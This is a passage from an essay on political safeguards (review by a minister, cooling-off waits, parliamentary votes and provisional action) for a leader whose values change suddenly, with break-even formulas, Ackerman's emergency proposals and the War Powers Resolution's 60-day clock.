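Some people do seem to change within three weeks, though her colleagues might still argue that people don't honestly abandon a lifelong view that fast. The psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed 55 volunteers who said that they had changed profoundly in a short time, and published their stories in *Quantum Change* (2001). Most still remembered the date and vivid details many years later. *The phenomenon of quantum change* (2004) describes such changes as sudden, dramatic and enduring, affecting emotion, thought and behaviour, and notes that most occur outside psychotherapy. Miller reports in *Featured Research* that a ten-year follow-up of the original participants also appeared in 2004.

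These studies can't show how often sudden changes last or turn out well. People volunteered because they had a transformation to talk about. Someone who had a revelation in March and felt foolish by June probably wouldn't have volunteered, and wouldn't have counted under a definition that requires the change to last. Following up with the same volunteers doesn't remove this selection bias. A vivid memory of the moment also doesn't show that the new values are sound, since a person could remember a cult's initiation just as clearly.

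The interviews do show that some people change abruptly and still stand by the change years later. An abrupt change may also have a long history that nobody else saw. Bien (2004), in *Quantum change and psychotherapy*, suggests that the difference between sudden change and the slower change typical of therapy may be one of perspective rather than substance. The head of government might have privately doubted her old priorities for a decade before the adviser's question prompted her to change them.

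A sudden change would be evidence of manipulation only if manipulated changes were sudden more often than honest ones, and none of these studies compared the two. The case for reviewing sudden changes therefore still depends on the lack of time for discussion, not on suspicion of the leader.

### When the ratifiers have not had the experience

A review works best when the leader can put her reasons into words. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences make this very difficult. Having a first child, for example, may teach people what being a parent is like in a way no description could, and may also change what they care about. Before the child is born, they can't work out how much they will value being a parent, and they have no obvious way to decide whether to judge the choice to have one by their current values or their later ones.

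Suppose the leader who wanted to end long solitary confinement had come to that view after spending two days in an isolation cell. Her cabinet has only her description of the experience. If Paul is right, the ministers are missing part of what she learned, and they are judging her new values by the standards she has just given up. They could consult former prisoners, but people whose values an experience has changed tend to judge that experience by their new values, as converts to a cult do when they recommend it.

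The ministers could spend two days in the cells before voting. This would give them evidence closer to hers, although a skilful manipulator might arrange such a visit to mislead them all. The budget order is less of a problem, because an argument persuaded the head of government, and she can write it down.

### Resisting a change because it is a change

Even ratifiers who understand the argument may reject it out of attachment to what they already have. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about whether to enhance human abilities. Under their test, people who think that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad must explain why the present level is about the best one. If they can't, they may simply be favouring the status quo.

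Suppose 3 per cent of the health budget already goes to projects for people not yet born. The ratifiers refuse to move another third of the budget there, so someone asks whether they want to cut the 3 per cent to zero. If they don't want that either, they have to explain why 3 per cent is roughly right.

The ratifiers may have a good answer. Closing wards in a single year would cause great harm, but that justifies moving the money slowly, not keeping the old share permanently. They might also appeal to a discount rate, under which deaths further in the future count for less. Parfit calculated that at 5 per cent a year, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years, and he thought this indefensible. He accepted that the distant future is harder to predict, but he did not accept that uncertainty grows at a steady yearly rate. Ratifiers who relied on a discount rate would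 have to answer these objections.

In a variation on the test, ratifiers imagine that the government had inherited the head of government's new budget and that she was proposing to move the money back to hospitals. If they would refuse that too, they are probably objecting to the change more than to the result.

The test can reveal a bias in the ratifiers, but it can't establish that the order is right. Ratifiers may also be biased against an order that came from manipulation, and the adviser could have taught her to use the test against her critics. Preferring an existing policy isn't always a bias, since a budget that has survived years of real criticism deserves some trust. But the trigger adds another bias because it requires review only for departures, so an old policy can continue for decades without anyone having to defend it. The ratifiers could correct for this by comparing the two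 budgets as if both were new proposals.

### Limiting the office, not the person

The best defence of an approval rule is that the money a head of government controls isn't hers. Before she commits public resources such as hospitals, she must give the people bound by that decision reasons they can accept. This defence gives her earlier values no authority over her later ones. She may still believe what she likes about future generations, argue for it on television and give away her own savings.

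This makes the finance minister's case unlike the Russian's. He was disposing of his own future property, and his wife had to decide whether to obey his earlier or later self. The minister doesn't have to choose between an earlier and a later head of government, because neither can move the money alone. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) includes a passage by the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza that combines the two ideas. Spinoza compares kings to Ulysses, but also observes that they usually tell their judges to apply the law without regard to persons, including the king himself. The judges can refuse an unlawful command without considering what the king was like before.

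Korsgaard argues that a group of people living in one territory becomes a state, able to act as one agent, when it adopts a procedure for settling conflicts and gives certain decisions authority. On this view, even if a leader's priorities change completely, the government's priorities don't change until that procedure is complete.

The head of government's reasons do not have to please everyone. Parfit (2002) observes that most of us would vote for a law that forces everyone, ourselves included, to pay taxes. A patient waiting for an operation might dislike the new budget and still accept that the argument for it has merit. She could ask him how he would divide resources between generations if he didn't know which one he would belong to, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls made famous. Telling him that she has come to care more about the future would give him no reason to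 accept a longer wait.

If the rule rests on this principle, it must apply to old policies as well as new ones, so reversing a decision should need no more approval than the original decision did. If parliament approved the old budget, it is fair to ask parliament to approve the replacement. But if the prison leader's predecessor had introduced long solitary confinement with a single signature, the principle would give no reason to require a cabinet vote before the leader can end it.

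### People who gain but have no vote

The defence fails when the people who would gain from a change have no say in approving it. If committing others requires reasons they can accept, this applies to the old policy as much as to the new one. A cabinet that refuses to end solitary confinement is committing 5,000 prisoners to stay in it without asking them. Turgot's peasants had no seat in the Parlement that defended their forced labour, and the black majority had no vote in de Klerk's referendum. The Parlement opposed change and the referendum's voters approved it, but neither vote showed that everyone living under the policy had accepted the reasons for it.

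Ratifiers could at least address their reasons to the people they have left out. "The public would feel less safe" might justify isolating a prisoner who has killed other inmates, but most of the 5,000 could reasonably reject that reason. The rule could also let a leader lift a burden on people who have no vote before seeking approval, but require approval before the leader imposes a new one.

That distinction doesn't settle whether the budget order needs approval, because the order helps people who don't yet exist by taking money from current patients, including children who can't vote either. A general exemption for orders that help people who can't vote would also be easy to abuse, since those people often can't contradict anyone who claims to speak for them. A leader could divert a third of a health budget to worthless projects in the name of people living eighty years from now, who can't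 object. The head of government should therefore still need approval, but the ratifiers should hear from an advocate she didn't choose, who would speak for future people, and from independent experts who have checked whether the projects would help them.

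## What each safeguard costs when the leader is right

If the head of government's values changed because she learned something, a cooling-off period postpones the improvement she wants, and a finance minister or a parliament may block it altogether. The earlier comparisons of harm prevented and good lost left out the losses caused by delay. Including them allows all three safeguards to be compared by the same measure.

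### The break-even formula

Let *p* be the share of reviewed value shifts that come from manipulation. Carrying out a manipulated shift does harm *H*, and carrying out a learned one brings a benefit *B*. The safeguard lets through a fraction *m* of the manipulated shifts and a fraction *l* of the learned ones. (In the first inequality, *m* was the fraction the safeguard stopped.) Waiting reduces the benefit of each learned shift by a fraction *d*.

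Without a safeguard, every manipulated shift does its full harm. With one, only the fraction *m* does, so the safeguard saves (1 − *m*)*H* on average for each manipulated shift. Every learned shift would have brought *B*. Now only the fraction *l* pass, and each of those keeps 1 − *d* of its benefit, so the average loss is (1 − *l*(1 − *d*))*B*. Multiplying the saving by *p* and the loss by 1 − *p* allows for how common each kind is. The saving is larger when

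*p* / (1 − *p*) > (*B* / *H*) × (1 − *l*(1 − *d*)) / (1 − *m*).

The left-hand side is the odds that manipulation caused a reviewed shift. Suppose *B* equals *H*, and the finance minister passes 30 per cent of manipulated shifts and 80 per cent of learned ones without delay. The right-hand side is then 0.2/0.7, or two to seven, so his review does more good than harm if manipulation caused more than two in nine of the shifts he sees, about 22 per cent.

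### Four cases on one scale

All the inputs in this table are assumptions. The pass rates for the reviewer and the five-member body are invented and come from the earlier examples. As in those examples, every manipulated order counts as bad and every learned one as good. The figures for the two-week wait are based on one manipulated leader in five withdrawing her order and no honest leader doing so. They also include a 5 per cent loss of benefit from the delay, which is what a policy would lose if it were going to last only forty weeks.

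| Safeguard | *m* | *l* | *d* | Benefit lost when the leader is right | Break-even *p* if *H* = *B* | Break-even *p* if *H* = 10*B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fresh reviewer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 22% | 2.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0 | 6% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Majority of five, sound view ahead of its time | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 | 68% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Two-week wait | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 2.4% |

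In the example of 100 policy reversals, manipulation lay behind 4 of the 23 that the trigger caught, or 17 per cent. If *H* equals *B*, only the majority vote is worth having, and only if the leader's contemporaries can recognise her view as sound. If a manipulated decision does ten times as much harm as a learned one does good, all four rows are worth having. A first nuclear strike probably belongs in the last column. The leader who wants to end long solitary confinement might argue that her decision has ten times as much to gain as to lose. The break-even share would then be 41 per cent for the majority vote and over 70 per cent for everything else in the table.

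The five-member body has almost no advantage over a single reviewer when the leader's new view is ahead of its time. The single reviewer breaks even at 46 per cent if he would approve such a view 40 per cent of the time.

The break-even share for the wait depends heavily on how many manipulated leaders withdraw. If only one in twenty does, it rises from 20 to 50 per cent. That low withdrawal rate may be more realistic for a change in moral views, which showed little sign of fading over two weeks in the experiments. If none withdraws, the wait only causes delay. However, the formula leaves out the benefit of postponing harm from manipulated orders. If postponement also reduces that harm by 5 per cent, the break-even share falls from 20 to 17 per cent.

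Advisory AIs have no row in the table because they have no vote, but they can change how well the reviewers judge. If they expose some false figures, so that the finance minister passes 20 per cent of manipulated orders instead of 30, his break-even share falls only from 22 to 20 per cent. If they instead help him see the merit of sound orders, so that he passes 90 per cent of those instead of 80, it falls to 12.5 per cent. At these pass rates, the clerk gains more by asking each system for the best case for the order than by asking for one more objection. The panel can also make review worse. If three similar systems share a bias against unfamiliar views, the minister might stop more orders of both kinds, passing 20 per cent of manipulated orders and 70 per cent of sound ones. His break-even share would then rise to 27 per cent, although he would catch more manipulation than before.

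### What the formula leaves out

A leader who expects a long review may stop reconsidering her values or keep her conclusions to herself. The ratifiers never see these cases, so *l* doesn't include them. If one honest leader in ten did either, the break-even share for the majority of five would rise from 6.5 to about 15 per cent. Manipulators who expect a review may also be deterred, which would have the opposite effect. No one has measured either effect.

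The formula also adds up benefits without regard to who receives them. In the prison example, a fraction *d* of 0.05 means two more weeks in isolation for each of 5,000 people, but the same value could describe a late tax refund. Someone who thinks torture is worse than the sum of its harms will want a much shorter wait for the prisoners than the formula gives.

Estimating *B* requires a moral judgement. Ratifiers who still hold the leader's old values will put the benefit of her new budget near or below zero and conclude that they lose nothing by adopting a strict safeguard. They can partly correct for this by assessing the safeguard under both the old values and the new ones. If it is worth having either way, they don't have to decide who is right.

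### Why adding safeguards can make things worse

A cautious government might require all the approvals: the finance minister's signature, then a two-week wait, then a majority vote. If each step works independently at the rates in the table, the sequence passes only 4 per cent of manipulated orders, but it also loses 28 per cent of the benefit from learned ones. Its break-even share when *H* equals *B* is 23 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the vote alone.

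The vote already stops 84 per cent of manipulated orders, so the other two steps can stop at most the remaining 16 per cent, but they still delay or block good orders. If *H* equals *B*, adding them to the vote would be worthwhile only if at least about 65 per cent of reviewed shifts came from manipulation. If *H* is ten times *B*, the threshold is about 15 per cent.

This changes if the steps help one another. If statisticians check the figures during a waiting period, parliament should be less likely to pass a bad order, and the wait adds no delay if parliament needs the time anyway. A right to appeal the finance minister's decisions to parliament also helps, because his mistakes then delay the benefit by weeks instead of preventing it.

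### Acting first and asking for approval afterwards

Provisional action lets the head of government immediately start the parts of her order that the government could undo. She could commission studies for her long-term projects today and cancel them next month, while the ward closures wait for approval.

Her colleagues have to compare what each kind of leader would do in the meantime. Let *h* be the fraction of a manipulated order's harm that occurs before the ratifiers decide. Compared with waiting for the same decision, acting provisionally gains *dB* on each learned order and costs *hH* on each manipulated one. Leaving aside the expense of undoing things, acting is better when

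(1 − *p*) × *d* × *B* > *p* × *h* × *H*.

With 19 honest orders for every 4 manipulated ones, acting at once is better if the harm done in the meantime is less than 4.75 times the benefit gained. If *B* equals *H* and both *d* and *h* are 5 per cent, acting is clearly better. But if a ward closure does nearly all its harm on the first day, *h* is close to 1 and waiting is better. The leader should therefore act at once on one half of her order and wait on the other, even though the chance that she has been manipulated is the same for both.

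### Ackerman's rising majorities

Lawyers have designed provisional powers for emergencies in which a government can't wait for a legislature to finish debating. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposed a system for the aftermath of a large terrorist attack, when a government may want to detain suspects without the usual evidence. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. The powers would then expire unless a majority voted to extend them for two or three months. Extending them for another two months would need 60 per cent of the votes, the next two months 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman wrote in The American Prospect that he had no stake in the exact figures.

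His main reason for raising the threshold is that people get used to emergency powers, and a government with a loyal majority could renew them indefinitely. Few governments can hold 80 per cent of a legislature for long. A leader who knows she will soon need her opponents' votes also has a reason to use the powers with restraint. And legislators who are afraid of looking weak just after an attack can vote yes at first, then say that they have supported the government twice and it is time to stop.

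South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. By simple majority, Parliament can approve a state of emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months. Every later extension needs a 60 per cent majority. Poland sets a hard limit of 90 days plus one extension of 60 days. Ackerman thinks a hard limit is a mistake because an emergency may outlast it, and the government will then be tempted to break the law.

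Requiring a larger majority for each renewal suits powers that ought to end, but the head of government's budget ought to continue if it is sound. In the five-member body, a good order has a 74 per cent chance of winning four votes. If newly chosen members had to renew it by that margin every two months, it would have only a 40 per cent chance of surviving three renewals. Ackerman's idea would work better if the rising threshold applied to extensions of the provisional period, while a simple majority could adopt the policy permanently. The leader then couldn't keep a policy going through repeated extensions, and she would have a reason to ask for a final decision.

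Two of his other rules carry over more directly. He would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all the executive's documents, because a leader who needs her opponents' votes has a strong reason to hide embarrassing facts. For the budget order, those documents should include any log of the head of government's conversations with her adviser. He would also let the powers begin only after an actual attack, since security services always report serious threats and nobody outside can check them. A rule that lets leaders act first in an emergency should also depend on something the public can see, such as hospital admissions in an epidemic, which an adviser would find much harder to fake than a forecast.

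Ackerman admits that mass detention would violate the rights of countless innocent people. Cole (2004) replied in *The Priority of Morality* that the plan has a moral blind spot. The detentions show a limit of provisional action, because someone held for two months under a temporary power does not get that time back when the power lapses.

### The sixty-day clock

The United States has had a rule of this kind for war since 1973. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, he must then stop using those forces within 60 days unless Congress has declared war, authorised the action, extended the deadline or is physically unable to meet because of an armed attack. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

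Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, argued for this arrangement in April 2026. He wrote that 60 days is enough for a president to take emergency measures and then hand the decision to elected representatives, according to CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices*. If Congress does nothing, the war is supposed to end, so its opponents don't have to win a vote.

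In practice, presidents have usually carried on, using several arguments. One concerns the report that starts the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) counted 160 reports under the law between 1975 and March 2015. Only one cited the section that starts the deadline, and the fighting it described was already over. The deadline also starts if a report is due but not submitted, but that helps only if someone can make the president accept that it was due.

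President Barack Obama took part in NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya without approval from Congress, arguing that the American role was too limited to count as "hostilities" and start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, as Telegraph India's *War Powers Resolution on Iran* recounts. The campaign lasted 222 days. In 1999, President Bill Clinton joined the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which lasted 78 days. Congress voted money for it but never agreed to approve or forbid it, and under the law, funding doesn't count as approval. When members of Congress sued, the courts declined to decide whether Clinton had broken the law, according to the political scientist Jasmine Farrier in NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026).

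In 2026, the Trump administration argued that a ceasefire stops the 60-day clock for getting Congress's approval of a war. The war with Iran began on 28 February and Trump notified Congress on 2 March, so the deadline was 1 May. A ceasefire began in April, and on 1 May Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities "have terminated". News Ghana's *Trump Tells Congress Iran Hostilities Are Over, Sidestepping War Powers Deadline* (2026) notes that American forces were still blockading Iranian ports and that Democrats rejected his reading of the law. In July, Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted. Sixty days later, the war was still going on without Congress's approval.

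Under the 1973 law, Congress can also order the troops home at any time by a concurrent resolution, which the president doesn't sign and can't veto. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that legislative vetoes in other laws were unconstitutional, and administrations of both parties have since said that this one can't bind them. Both chambers passed such a resolution on Iran in June 2026, and Trump ignored it, as Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. The law was written to end a war if Congress did nothing, but a war can now continue unless Congress passes an ordinary bill to end it, which would need two-thirds of each chamber to overcome Trump's veto.

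The deadline did have some effect. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to end the war for the first time in September because 60 days had passed since the July notice. The measure failed 49 to 50. When a similar one failed 48 to 51 in November, Tillis voted against it and said he would act through funding decisions instead. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri also opposed it, arguing that the operation no longer met the legal definition of hostilities, but said he might support cutting off money for offensive operations.

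Nobody has shown that any of these presidents had changed his values, and many of them considered the law an unconstitutional limit on their office. But their record shows that a deadline for a leader's provisional orders is likely to fail if an order lapses only when she agrees that it has. The lapse should instead remove someone else's authority to act. For example, the finance ministry's power to pay for the new projects could expire on a date set in the original order. Pausing the projects shouldn't reset the deadline, and the ratifiers, the hospitals or any affected citizen should be able to ask a court to enforce it. Even control of the money has limits. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont warned that the president can move funds within the Pentagon.

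### When doing nothing can't be undone

Waiting sometimes removes an option, although the case for making irreversible acts wait assumes that it keeps both open. Suppose part of the head of government's money would buy a wetland that protects a city from floods, and a developer will otherwise drain it next week. If the ratifiers take two weeks, they have in effect rejected the purchase. In the formula, *d* is 1 for that part of the order, and a wait that stops one manipulated leader in five breaks even only when 83 per cent of reviewed shifts come from manipulation.

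*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such cases may become common because AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, bringing a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Some opportunities would close early. For instance, agreements to share power after highly capable AI arrives may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold that power. But people would think no faster, and many institutions would still run on fixed schedules.

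The approval of COVID vaccines in the United States is a small example of the delay a safeguard can cause. The meeting to consider emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The paper suggests this may have been because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. But the paper's other main example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, supports waiting. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

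A fixed two-week wait can be too long for a decision about a vaccine and too short for one about a hospital budget. The rule should let whoever is holding the decision shorten the wait when a specific opportunity is about to close, and should require the leader to name the opportunity and the date it closes. The finance minister could check both. He would also look for a smaller step that preserves the choice, such as paying the developer for a two-month option on the wetland. The city would then not lose the wetland before parliament voted, though the government would lose the price of the option if parliament refused the order.

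A manipulator can invent deadlines as well as emergencies. Fraudsters often say there is no time to ask anyone, so the minister has reason to check the date with the developer himself.

### A timeline for the budget order

Suppose the head of government signs her order on 1 March 2027. The arrangement below uses all four safeguards, but only parliament can refuse the order outright. Parliament has this role because it approved the old budget.

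| Date | What happens | If it goes against her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The finance ministry sees that the order moves more than 10 per cent of a budget and holds the money. She stops discussing the subject with her adviser. The clerk sends a neutral question, the order and the official statistics to three AI systems from different developers. | |
| 4 March | The systems' answers reach her, the finance minister and the budget committee together. Statisticians check every disputed figure. | She can withdraw or correct the order. |
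| 10 March | The finance minister, who has already written down a provisional verdict, hears her case and rules. If he signs, 2 per cent of the health budget goes to projects that the government can cancel. | No money moves yet, but the order stays alive. |
| 15 March | The two-week wait ends. An official brings her the order with the strongest objections. If she signs again, the government publishes it. | The order lapses and any projects stop. |
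| 16 March to 23 April | The budget committee, with an opposition chair, reads the adviser's log and hears from hospitals, patients, independent experts and an advocate for future people. | |
| 30 April | Parliament votes, by simple majority. | If it refuses or doesn't vote, the ministry's authority to pay for the projects ends that day. |
| From 1 July | The ministry moves about 11 per cent of the original health budget a year for three years, closing wards last. | Parliament can reverse the policy at any time by simple majority. |

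The leader could have moved 2 per cent of the budget on her own authority if she had wanted nothing more. Because this transfer is the first instalment of a larger order, it needs the finance minister's signature and lapses after 60 days. Parliament can extend that period once, to 29 June, and needs 60 per cent of the votes to do so.

Most of the benefits are decades away, so we can assume a two-month delay loses only 1 per cent of them. If parliament judges as well as the five-member body in the table, and the other steps only inform it, the arrangement breaks even when about 7 per cent of reviewed shifts come from manipulation, compared with 23 per cent for the strict sequence.

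If someone has manipulated the head of government, the false figures will probably come to light in the first week. She may then withdraw the order, embarrassed, before any ward has closed. If she goes ahead, parliament will vote knowing which figures were false and which objections the adviser left out. The public might lose part of the 2 per cent. The arrangement would work less well against a manipulator who used accurate figures but a one-sided selection of arguments, because parliament would have to notice what was missing.

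If she has learned something, she gets an early start on the projects and, with luck, a vote in her favour by the end of April. She will also have heard objections that her adviser never raised, and may have changed the order to address them. The leader who wants to end solitary confinement could follow the same schedule but move the prisoners on the first day.

Parliament may still refuse a sound order because its members can't yet see what the leader has seen. She can bring it back in March 2028, after a year of arguing for it, but patients and hospitals will have planned that year around the old budget, and anything that needed this year's money to survive will be gone.
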